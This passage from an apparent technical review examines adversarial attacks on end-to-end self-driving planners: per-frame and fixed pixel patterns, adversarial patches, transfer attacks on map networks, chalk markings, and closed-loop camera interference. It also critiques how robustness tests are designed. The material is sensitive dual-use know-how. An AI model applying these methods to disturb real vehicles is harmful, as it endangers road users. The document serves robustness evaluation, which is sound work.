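| GTRS-DP | 46.0% | 24.3% | 80.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 45.0% | 44.7% | 72.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16.8% | 16.4% | 39.8% |

The generic attacks are weaker, but a planner that loses 45% of its score is still unsafe. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that DERAIL and DP-Attacker differ only in their objective, but their appendix lists two more differences. DP-Attacker starts from a random pattern, and it runs the planner in training mode, which for diffusion planners means random noise levels. These differences could explain part of the gap.

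The DERAIL attack follows a gradient that partly aligns with the gradient of a separate measure of collision. Across the scenes in two recordings, the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.35 and 0.50. For DP-Attacker, it was close to zero in both recordings.

A similarity of 0.35 is high for camera images with 4.3 million pixel values, where two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.0005. The similarity is partly due to DERAIL's design, since its forward component is meant to cause collisions. Still, it supports the view that the harm an image change does depends mainly on how closely its direction matches one that leads to a dangerous plan.

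A simple random-noise control would make each pixel value of the front image 8 grey levels brighter or darker at random and score the resulting plan. If the planners' scores hardly changed, the damage from DERAIL could be attributed to the direction of its perturbation. If they dropped by 20%, part of the damage would come from a general sensitivity to fine-grained noise, which a car could encounter without any attacker.

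### One pattern for every frame

Computing a DERAIL pattern takes one to two seconds, which is too slow for a camera that delivers many images per second. An attacker could avoid this delay by preparing one pattern in advance and adding it to every image. Bouzidi and colleagues tested this approach on ten recordings.

| Planner | Loss, new pattern for each frame | Loss, one fixed pattern | Collisions with the fixed pattern |
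|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8% | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8% | 75.6% | 44.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.6% | 28.1% | 15.2% |

The fixed pattern retained more than half of the attack's effect on every planner, and on GTRS-DP it did slightly more damage than the patterns found individually for each frame. The search for those individual patterns could have chosen the fixed pattern every time, so its attacks on GTRS-DP fell short of the worst case.

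The result suggests that some directions in image space lead these planners to bad plans on many different roads. If every scene had its own dangerous direction, a fixed pattern would have little effect. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that GTRS-DP's features may be unusually uniform across scenes, but they did not test this.

A patch on a nearby vehicle has a much weaker effect. With a computed patch, DiffusionDrive's score fell by 13.4% and its collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%. GTRS-Aug's score fell by 7.4%, and the other two planners' scores fell by about 3%.

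The paper calls this attack physical, although software pasted the patch into recorded images and nobody printed one. Each patch was also computed for one recording and tested on scenes from that same recording. A printed patch on an unfamiliar road, seen through a real lens and in changing light, would probably have less effect. The increase in DiffusionDrive's collisions is still serious, because an attacker can use a patch without access to the car's camera feed.

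### How well do attacks transfer between models?

Transfer tests address the most common objection to these results, that no outsider would have the weights of a commercial driving model. In these tests, researchers compute the altered images on one model and test them on another.

Zeng and colleagues tested TransFuser and SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model, with a grey-box attack called Adversarial Flow Matching. The attack uses gradients from the model's Transformer, the part built around attention, but doesn't need the planning head. An image generator redraws the camera image with small changes that disturb the Transformer's features, especially in the road area. The table compares the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack. The shift is how far each waypoint moves, on average, between the clean and perturbed plans. A failure is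 a collision, a plan that leaves the road or a large departure from the lane.

| Images computed on → tested on | Shift, Flow Matching | Shift, PGD | Failures, Flow Matching | Failures, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser → TransFuser, busy junctions | 3.7 m | 5.8 m | 69% | 85% |
| TransFuser → TransFuser, main roads | 4.9 m | 6.0 m | 88% | 92% |
| SimLingo → SimLingo, day | 3.4 m | 6.8 m | 87% | 95% |
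| SimLingo → SimLingo, night | 3.0 m | 6.2 m | 86% | 97% |
| SimLingo → TransFuser | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 13% | 8% |
| TransFuser → SimLingo | 1.2 m | 1.3 m | 47% | 51% |

When the attacker had access to the tested model, the plans moved by 3 m to 7 m per waypoint, roughly one to two lane widths if the movement was sideways. The larger PGD shifts don't show how mild perturbations affect plans, because the attack visibly distorted the images. Those images scored between 0.72 and 0.80 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The Flow Matching images scored 0.96 for SimLingo by day but only about 0.88 for TransFuser, where the distortion may also be noticeable. Zeng and colleagues rely on such similarity measures to call the attack imperceptible.

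Transfer to TransFuser was weak, with the shift falling from about 4 m to 0.5 m and only 13% of the images causing a failure. Transfer in the other direction looks much stronger, but the results are suspicious because six attacks that alter images in very different ways, including one that only changes colours, had nearly the same effect. All six moved SimLingo's plan by 1.2 m to 1.3 m, with failure rates between 45% and 51%. The colour attack even moved the plan further when transferred (1.21 m) than when computed on SimLingo itself in daytime scenes (0.98 m).

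The numbers are so similar that much of the shift probably comes from something the six tests share, perhaps the choice of scenes or the conversion of images from one model's format to the other's. Testing a random change of similar size, sent through the same conversion, would show how much of the 1.2 m is due to the attack. Without that test, the claim by Zeng and colleagues that any driving model with a Transformer "remains highly susceptible" goes well beyond their evidence.

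Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which use different encoders and image resolutions. They found some transfer between GTRS planners, which share both. A pattern computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's PDMS from 86 to 78, and one computed on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's from 87 to 81. These drops are far smaller than those from direct attacks, and they again appear to have been measured on 79 scenes. The results are consistent with transfer depending on shared components, but three related planners are too few to establish this.

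### Attacking the map to move the plan

An attacker may also be able to target a planner through a published model that does part of the same job. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on MapTR, a network that draws road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings from six camera images. The method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator to redraw a nuScenes scene with the same road layout but different shadows or a wet surface, and searches for versions in which MapTR makes mistakes.

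Based on the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper, the redrawn images differ from the originals by roughly 8 to 12 grey levels in root mean square, similar to noise with σ = 10. But MapTR detected only 3.4 road boundaries per scene instead of 8.1. When a conventional path-search program planned a route on the faulty map, the route crossed a boundary in 52% of scenes.

The paper's headline claim that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned trajectories is much weaker than it sounds, because it counts every scene in which the cost of the path-search program's route rose by any amount. In a related test with the opposite aim of adding false boundaries, a roadside patch that barely changed the number of detected boundaries still scored 87% on this measure. The measure has the same flaw as DERAIL's success rate.

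The test most relevant to end-to-end driving used VAD, which plans directly from camera images. The researchers computed the altered images using only MapTR, without access to VAD's weights. VAD's plan apparently moved by 0.54 m on average. It is unclear from the average how much of that was sideways, and part of it may come from redrawing the images with an image generator, which alters fine detail even without an attack.

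The MIRAGE paper cites VAD among the driving systems that have adopted MapTR's approach, so this is another case of transfer between related models.

The researchers also drew rough copies of some patterns in chalk on a closed road. As the researchers had predicted, MapTR then missed road markings or detected ones that weren't there. This shows that an attacker could use a model's gradients in advance and later influence a camera without access to the car's software, though the test supports this only for the map, not for the plan of an end-to-end model.

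### Is the attacker's access realistic?

The objection about access is largely right for an outsider attacking a proprietary model. The strongest attacks need the model's weights, and most also need control of the camera feed. Someone who can rewrite every frame inside a car may have simpler ways to make it crash. The transfer results do not support the idea that having access to any one driving model is enough to attack any other.

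The objection is weaker when a manufacturer builds on published parts. Wang and colleagues (MIRAGE) point out that commercial perception models increasingly start from open architectures and pretrained weights. If a company leaves a public image encoder unchanged, anyone can compute gradients through it. Retraining the encoder is probably the most important case in practice, but neither the DERAIL tests nor the Adversarial Flow Matching tests establish how much protection remains in that case.

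Developers have the model's weights, so they can use these attacks to look for weaknesses before a car goes on the road. The results on GTRS-Aug matter to them even if no outsider could reproduce the attack. Changing ordinary images by at most 2 grey levels can make the planner produce dangerous plans, and a test with random noise could easily miss this.

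## Does a moved plan become a crash when the car keeps driving?

Most of the results so far come from open-loop tests, in which the car never drives the planned trajectory. A moving car follows only the first fraction of a second of each plan before the model replaces it with a new one. The feedback between the car's motion and its next plan can make an image disturbance almost harmless or far more dangerous, depending mainly on how long it lasts.

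### One bad plan, or one after another

A hypothetical car replans ten times a second and drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 0.8 m free on each side. A single disturbed image produces a plan that drifts steadily to the left and ends 2 m off course after four seconds. But the car follows this plan for only a tenth of a second, so it moves only 5 cm to the left. The next image is clean, and the next plan steers back. If each new plan removes 5% of the remaining offset before the next one replaces it, the car is less than 2 cm off centre two seconds later.

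Now suppose the same disturbance affects every image, as a low sun in the camera might. Each plan pushes the car another 5 cm to the left and still removes 5% of the existing offset. With $y_k$ as the offset in metres after $k$ plans,

$$y_{k+1} = 0.95\,y_k + 0.05 .$$

The offset grows to 1 m, where the correction equals the push. The side of the car crosses the lane marking after 3.2 seconds, although no single plan pushed the car by more than 5 cm.

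This second example is optimistic because it assumes that the model corrects equally well from any position. A model trained by imitation learns mostly from images taken near the lane centre, so it may respond badly to views from elsewhere. If the invented model stops correcting once the car is more than 0.5 m off centre, the car keeps drifting at half a metre per second. After five seconds it is 2.3 m off centre, and most of it is in the next lane.

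Replanning can correct a steering error, but it cannot recover lost braking distance. At 72 km/h a car travels 20 m per second, so if a disturbance hides a stopped vehicle for one second, every later plan has 20 m less road for braking.

A long drive also gives rare errors more chances to occur. Suppose a disturbance causes a collision in 1% of four-second stretches. A three-minute drive contains 45 such stretches, so if they are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 36%. A failure rate that looks small in an open-loop table can mean a high chance of collision over a whole trip.

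### Disturbed cameras on one CARLA route

Sahu and colleagues tested two models in closed loop, TransFuser and InterFuser. InterFuser also has a safety controller that constrains the model's output before it reaches the steering, throttle and brake. Both models combine cameras with a laser scanner, and the researchers disturbed only the cameras. Every drive followed the same 1,130 m route through dense traffic. The simulator advanced in 0.05-second steps and paused at each step until the model produced its output, so slow computation could not cause a crash.

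They simulated three kinds of disturbance in software:

- blur, of the kind that sound waves can cause by misleading the motion sensors of an image stabiliser;
- coloured stripes, of the kind that electromagnetic interference can cause while the image travels from the sensor to the processor;
- a digital change that adds faint traces of objects that are not there, with a limit of 4 or 8 on the change to any pixel value, presumably in grey levels.

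The attacker in this study has no access to the driving models and cannot query them. The table gives the driving score when the disturbance affected every image, every fourth image, or every eleventh image, which is just under twice a second at 20 images a second.

| Disturbance | TransFuser: every image | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
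| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Digital, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Digital, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

On unaltered images, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser scored 74.2. InterFuser committed no infractions on that drive, but it stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time.

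The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 99%, comes from a severe test in which every image was blurred. TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Sahu and colleagues note that a human observer can see blur this strong, so the result doesn't concern mild perturbations. The fall is also this large partly because the test used CARLA's older scoring rule. Under the newer one, the same drive would score about 7 instead of 0.1.

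With strong interference in every image, TransFuser scored almost as badly, although its drive was much less dangerous than a drive through town with 11 collisions. The car left its lane at the start and got stuck after about 3 m, or 0.26% of the route, and the simulator recorded no infraction.

Only the digital change is clearly mild. At a limit of 4, TransFuser had three collisions when the change affected every image, seven when it affected every fourth and one when it affected every eleventh. InterFuser did better but still had serious failures. Given the penalty factors, its score of 50 at a limit of 8 in every image implies a single collision with a pedestrian.

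### How much can single drives show?

Except with blur, the scores do not change consistently with the strength of the disturbance. TransFuser drove perfectly with medium or high interference in every fourth image but scored 13 with low interference. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the stripes did more harm when they covered something important. That may be right, but they report only one result for each setting. They also acknowledge in the appendix that the simulator is partly random and that a slight change in one command can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves for the rest of the drive. One collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 60, so many of the differences in the table depend on one or two events.

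The digital results are more convincing taken together. All 12 drives with the digital change had at least one infraction, and neither of the two clean drives had any. If the change made no difference, the chance that a model's clean drive would be the only one of its seven without an infraction is at most one in seven, so the chance of this happening for both models is at most one in 49. This is decent evidence that small image changes caused some of the infractions, but little can be concluded from it about how many. Ten clean drives per model would have made the baseline far more reliable.

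The study also has no drives with random noise, so it is unclear whether the traces of false objects caused the harm or whether any change of that size would have. *Adversarial Driving* (2023), an earlier closed-loop attack that Sahu and colleagues describe, compared its attack with random noise and found the noise less effective. But it used a simpler model with one camera on roads without traffic, and its attacker had full access to the model.

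These results seem to conflict with open-loop tests, in which attacks transferred weakly between models. The length of a drive may explain part of the difference, because a pattern that rarely causes a dangerous plan in a single image is more likely to cause one over thousands of images.

In the 12 drives with the digital change, the car's average distance from the lane centre was between 0.10 m and 0.38 m, compared with 0.23 m and 0.14 m on the clean drives. Most collisions happened while the car was close to the middle of its lane. It probably failed to brake or give way, though the paper does not report the planned trajectories that would confirm this. This fits the argument about feedback, since later plans can correct a sideways error but cannot recover lost braking distance. A test that measures only how far a car strays from its lane would therefore have missed most of these failures.

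Continuous blur showed the opposite pattern. TransFuser's average distance from the lane centre rose to 1.47 m and InterFuser's to 5.13 m, and InterFuser spent 45% of its drive outside its lane. When only every fourth image was blurred, both distances fell to or below their clean values. The clean images in between were evidently enough for steering, as in the first invented example, but TransFuser still had three collisions.

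Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two models also differ in how they combine their sensors and what they predict. InterFuser completed the whole route on all 15 drives with the digital change or interference, but not on the clean drive. The disturbances may have prevented some of its needless stops along with necessary ones, which would make it both faster and less safe.

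### Low sun on a real car

Early evidence from a real road comes from *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which tested end-to-end models on a Lexus that drove with a single front camera. The models had learned lane following from about two hours of recorded driving, which a simulator expanded with synthetic views. The team ran three trials at different times of day, and a human took over whenever the car left the road.

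Most of these interventions happened between about 3 and 4 pm, when the sun was most likely to shine straight into the camera. The models failed most often at one sharp turn, where direct sunlight combined with reflections from snow beside the road. When the camera pointed at the sun, the steering tended to swing back and forth, and an ordinary end-to-end model repeatedly overshot the lane centre. The same drive went more smoothly at noon and in the evening.

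The swinging is a plausible example of a lasting disturbance acting through feedback, but the evidence that sunlight caused it is observational. The team did not drive the same turn at the same hour with the sun shaded, and a sharp turn is difficult in any light. They also describe the images as severely corrupted, so the trials did not test their introduction's claim that even a slight change in sunlight could drastically affect such a system.

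The paper's main proposal was to build a stability condition into the model. It uses a control Lyapunov function, a number $V$ that is zero when the car is in the lane centre and pointing along the road, and grows as the car moves away from that state. The model may choose only steering and speed commands that make $V$ shrink at a minimum rate $\lambda$:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\lambda V .$$

If the condition always holds, $V$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the car returns to the lane centre from wherever it starts. The model adjusts the form of $V$ to the camera image. It gives more weight to the sideways offset when the car is far from the centre and to the heading when it is near, which reduces overshooting. In a simulator, the average distance from the lane centre was 0.22 with this method and 0.57 with the ordinary end-to-end model.

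The guarantee is weaker against glare than it looks, because the model estimates the car's offset and heading from the camera image that the glare alters. If glare shifts the estimated lane centre by 1 m, the condition makes the car converge on a line 1 m from the true centre, and a faster controller brings it to that wrong line sooner. The full condition includes a term for how the image changes over time, which could in principle limit the effect of a sudden flash, but Wang and colleagues set this term to zero and left it to later work.

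A second addition addressed unreliable estimates more directly. The model outputs a range of possible offsets and headings instead of one value for each. It then draws several samples from that range, computes a command for each sample and selects the command where most of them cluster. This reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 1.29 m to 0.84 m in the trials with the strongest sunlight. The improvement is useful, but 0.84 m would still put the car from the invented example slightly over the lane marking, and the comparison is based on very few drives.

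### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The largest body of evidence from public roads is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). FSD is a driver-assistance system that observes the road only with cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

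NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall but is not a finding of a defect. The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

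If the cameras stay blinded, replanning cannot correct for a lead vehicle that the model has missed, and the driver is the remaining safeguard. At 72 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 59 m to stop, so a warning has to come roughly three seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. NHTSA's summaries do not give the warning times in the nine crashes, but the phrase "immediately before" suggests less than three seconds.

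Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said that a newer way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for test results to support this claim (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

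Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The investigation appears to have remained open in the autumn. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation in the present tense when reporting a crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that any visual limitation played a part, so the crash is not evidence about visibility.

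The Tesla case is weaker evidence of trajectory fragility than its scale suggests. The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This may exclude general rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. When dust or glare hides the vehicle ahead, the change to the image is no longer small. NHTSA's documents also do not establish that the software in each crash was an end-to-end driving model.

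The figures do not give a crash rate either, because the 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, and the summaries do not state how far they drove with it in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help, but it would also need to know how much of that mileage was in poor visibility. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying all crashes uniformly. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

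One of the requests could produce more direct evidence. For every relevant crash, NHTSA wants video and a graphical rendering that shows FSD's planned path and the other road users. The rendering would show whether the plan ran straight through a vehicle that the cameras had missed, but it would show only the plan made from the degraded images. To find out how far the glare or dust had moved the plan, Tesla would have to run the same software on a reconstruction of the scene in clear conditions and compare the two plans.

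## What must a robustness test hold fixed, and which protocols do so?

If a plan hardly changes under noise or fog, the model may have recognised the same scene in the altered camera image, or it may barely be using the image. To tell these apart, a test also needs an image change that should alter the plan, and it must ensure that the model can't work out the correct plan from its other inputs.

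### Speed as a substitute for sight

AD-MLP scored well on nuScenes without cameras, using the car's current state and past trajectory. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past trajectory because in recorded data it comes from a human driver, not the model. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command. The table compares it with two camera-based planners, each with and without the car's state as input. All values are averages over one, two and three seconds.

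| Planner | Uses cameras | Receives the car's state | Distance from recorded path | Collisions | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
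| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

The blind network matches both camera planners on distance and collision rate. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the straight, simple driving that dominates the dataset. But the kerb measure they introduced does show a benefit from the cameras, since UniAD's plans hit a kerb about half as often as Ego-MLP's.

They then added snow, fog, glare or rain to VAD's images. The distance between its planned path and the recorded one rose from 0.37 m to between 0.44 m and 0.45 m, and the collision rate fell slightly in all four conditions, even though rain cut the accuracy of VAD's road map from 47.0 to 13.0. Blank images, which disabled perception, also left the planning scores largely unaffected. A false speed reading did affect planning, and when the speed was set to 100 m/s, the model produced wildly impractical paths. Without the blank-image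 control, the weather results would be mistaken for excellent robustness.

The shortcut also weakens a precaution used in most open-loop tests, which keep the speed input at its recorded value so that only the image changes. The recorded value comes from a person who drove with a clear view. If that driver was already braking for a cyclist, the model receives the deceleration together with the foggy image and can keep braking without detecting the cyclist.

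Some nuScenes planners do depend on their cameras. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), blank images raised the BridgeAD planner's error from 0.59 m to 2.76 m and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. The new error is more than three times what Li and colleagues measured for driving straight on, so the blank images probably did more than withhold information. They are unfamiliar inputs and can push a plan somewhere it would not go with no camera at all. The blank-image control is therefore more informative when the plan barely changes, which shows that the camera contributes little. A large change may mean that the model uses the camera or that it is just reacting to a strange input.

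### Taking the image away from a driving VLA

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of control to Impromptu-VLA, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model receives one front image and a text prompt that contains the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. The paper tests it open-loop on nuScenes and closed-loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator for safety-critical scenarios, with 30 runs of each scenario. A higher NCAP score means safer driving.

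| Change to the visual input | Error on nuScenes | NCAP score | Collision rate in NeuroNCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise in place of the image | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution reduced by 50% | 0.316 m | 1.473 | 78.0% |
| Resolution reduced by 75% | 0.318 m | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
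| Image features shuffled in blocks of 8 | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image altogether raised this model's open-loop error by only 2.2 cm, or 7%. The increase of less than 3% after a 90% loss of resolution is therefore almost no evidence of how robust the model is.

Removing the image lowered the closed-loop score by 14.6%, and He and colleagues conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision than open-loop errors suggest. One likely reason is that in closed-loop testing, the past motion in the prompt comes from the model's own driving. In one scenario, a stationary car blocks the path the original driver took. The model slows down when it has the image but continues close to the original path when it doesn't.

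The scores do not reliably support finer distinctions. The model crashed in 76.6% of runs even with a perfect image, so seeing the road prevented few collisions. Shuffling the image features in blocks raised the score by 8%. He and colleagues attribute this to more cautious driving, but they report no margins of error, and it could equally be chance. Changes of about 5% are therefore hard to interpret. The drops of about 30% at low resolution are more convincing. They are larger than the drop with no image, so a misleading image seems to be worse than none, as with BridgeAD.

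### Two edits to the same scene

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this ambiguity in *Beyond the Leaderboard* by editing each scene in two ways. One edit removes a pedestrian, which should change the plan if the pedestrian was in the way. The other relights the scene to look like night, which they assume should not change the plan.

Let $X^O$ be the plan from the original image, $X^R$ the plan after the pedestrian's removal and $X^N$ the plan after relighting. The mean distance between two plans, $\bar D$, covers 26 moments, from 0 to 2.5 seconds in steps of a tenth. The faithfulness displacement $F$ and the interference displacement $I$ are then

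$$F=\bar D(X^O,X^R),\qquad I=\bar D(X^O,X^N).$$

$I$ is the clean-to-perturbed deviation for one particular image change. $F$ has the same form, but here movement can be a good sign.

To remove a pedestrian, the software outlines the figure and replaces it with generated background. For the one model that also uses a laser scanner, it deletes the corresponding laser points. The relighting lowers the colour saturation, raises each pixel value to the power 2.2, multiplies it by 0.45, and adds a blue tint and light noise. Before the tint and noise, a mid-grey pixel drops from 128 to about 25.

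A separate object detector then checks the edits. It finds the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the relit ones. The removal therefore usually works, but the detector misses about one pedestrian in ten when the scene is darkened. In those images, the relighting may have hidden something that matters. Yang and colleagues also pasted generated patches onto empty road to measure how much the patch itself changes a plan. The patch accounted for 5% to 17% of the removal effect.

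Some invented numbers show why a test needs both displacements. Four models receive an image with a pedestrian standing in the car's path.

| Invented model | $F$ | $I$ | $F/I$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 m | 0.01 m | 2 | Steady, but almost blind to the pedestrian |
| B | 1.50 m | 0.05 m | 30 | Responds to the pedestrian and not to the light |
| C | 1.50 m | 1.60 m | 0.9 | Moves after either edit |
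| D | 0.02 m | 1.60 m | 0.01 | Responds only to the light |

A lighting test alone would rank A first, ahead of B. A removal test alone could not distinguish B from C. The ratio alone is not enough either, because A passes Yang and colleagues' reference threshold of 1 even though its plan moves only 2 cm for a person in the road. Papers should report the ratio and both distances in metres.

Even model B may be dangerous, because $F$ measures how far the plan moves but not which way. A plan that moves 1.5 m towards the pedestrian has the same $F$ as one that moves 1.5 m away. Yang and colleagues therefore count a response as genuine avoidance only if the plan moved by at least 0.5 m and its average clearance from the pedestrian's later positions grew by at least 0.5 m. If there is also a plan for the relit image, $F$ must exceed $I$ as well.

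### Six models and a pedestrian

The team tested six released models on nuScenes frames with pedestrians near the car's path. Their ratio is the mean $F$ divided by the mean $I$.

| Model | $F/I$ | Length of plan relative to the human's | Planned speed after relighting | Clearance after relighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | 0.50 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | 0.23 | 0.79 | +12% | −0.24 m |
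| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | −8% | +0.15 m |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | 2.19 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | 1.01 | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.13 | −2% | +0.03 m |

Relighting moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did. This was also true among edits that passed the detector check, where removal moved the plans 0.30 to 0.64 times as far as relighting did.

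In the dark, DiffusionDrive, LTF and SimLingo planned to drive faster and passed closer to the pedestrian. The rise in speed is the clearest sign of fragility, because a model that slowed down might be driving sensibly. DiffusionDriveV2, the only model with laser data, slowed down and kept more distance.

The models also showed little sign of avoiding pedestrians. On 246 NAVSIM scenes, the team repeated the test with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s, since the real car was stationary in most of the recordings. Across all models and speeds, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be in 787 cases. Only 15 of the responses (1.9%) counted as avoidance. At the recorded speed, plans shifted noticeably in 121 cases, which increased clearance in 43 and reduced it in 42. Collisions depended mainly on how far a model planned to drive. DiffusionDrive rarely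 reached the pedestrian because its plans were half as long as the human driver's.

The ratios are harder to interpret than they look in the table because they depend on how strong the relighting is, and Yang and colleagues call it a "large edit". In *Lost in Fog*, the darkening to 0.4 leaves a mid-grey pixel at about 51, twice as bright as under this relighting. A gentler version would probably lower $I$ and raise the ratios, although $I$ would have to shrink by a factor of between two and four for them to reach 1. The results therefore do not show how these models respond to a mild visual perturbation, but running the same edit at several strengths would.

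The ratio also does not show the size of the movement. Alpamayo 1.5 and DiffusionDrive have nearly the same ratio, yet relighting changed DiffusionDrive's speed by 37% and Alpamayo's by 2%. Alpamayo's displacements may both be small, or the dark images may speed up some of its plans and slow down others.

The low avoidance rate is also hard to interpret. The test is open-loop and covers only 2.5 seconds, so a model that would brake a moment later gets no credit. AutoVLA receives four successive frames from each camera, and if the recorded car was standing still, those frames contradict an input speed of 8 m/s. SimLingo was trained in simulation, so real photographs differ from its training data. Yang and colleagues fixed DiffusionDrive's random seed but do not report how far its plans move when only the seed changes. *Lost in Fog* lacks the same control.

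Standard scores would have revealed little of this. Removing the pedestrian changed the models' average distance from the human path by at most 0.07 m. The models' EPDMS ranking over all 783 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore was almost uncorrelated (−0.09) with their ranking over the 246 near-pedestrian scenes.

One strength of the study is that the team fixed seven predictions from 88 Boston frames before computing anything for 148 Singapore frames. Four held, including the prediction that lighting would affect every model's plan more than the pedestrian would. The models also kept their order by plan length, but only 60% of the exact values stayed within their Boston margins. Establishing the lighting result takes at most 14 frames per model, while establishing whether a model responds to danger at all takes between 57 and an estimated 1,326, because few frames call for a reaction.

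### Noise limits for different kinds of scene

A test that holds the scene fixed can still mislead if it averages results over very different scenes. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) reanalyzed their Alpamayo R1 results and set a separate noise limit for each driving task. The limit is the strongest tested noise at which the mean ADE stays below 1.15 times its clean value. They also took the plans whose explanation had changed, sorted them into six bands by how far the plans moved, and treated the top two bands as severe. Plans in those two bands moved by an average of 76 m and 124 m as whole-trajectory norms, or roughly 9.5 m and 15.5 m per waypoint.

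| Task | Scenes | Noise limit σ (95% interval) | Allowed rise in ADE | Severe, among plans with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 0.20 m | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 0.26 m | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 0.23 m | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 0.47 m | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 0.37 m | 11.8% |
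| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 0.32 m | 8.8% |

The allowed rise is 15% of each task's clean error, calculated here from the published values. A seventh task, edging right around an obstacle, had a limit of 30 but only seven scenes.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that a single limit of σ = 50 for all driving is too strict for four of the six tasks. They attribute this to differences in the precision each task needs. Traffic lights and crossing cars remain visible through heavy noise, whereas following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of distance. This is plausible, but the data do not establish it, because all six intervals include both 50 and 70, so no task differs clearly from the overall limit.

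The overall limit is σ = 50 rather than 70 because of a 5 mm difference: for the scenes with a task label, the mean ADE at σ = 70 was 2.214 m and the budget was 2.209 m. A percentage budget also allows a larger rise in error on tasks that the model already does badly. A rise of 0.30 m would exceed the budget for vehicle following but not for stop signals, where the clean error is larger.

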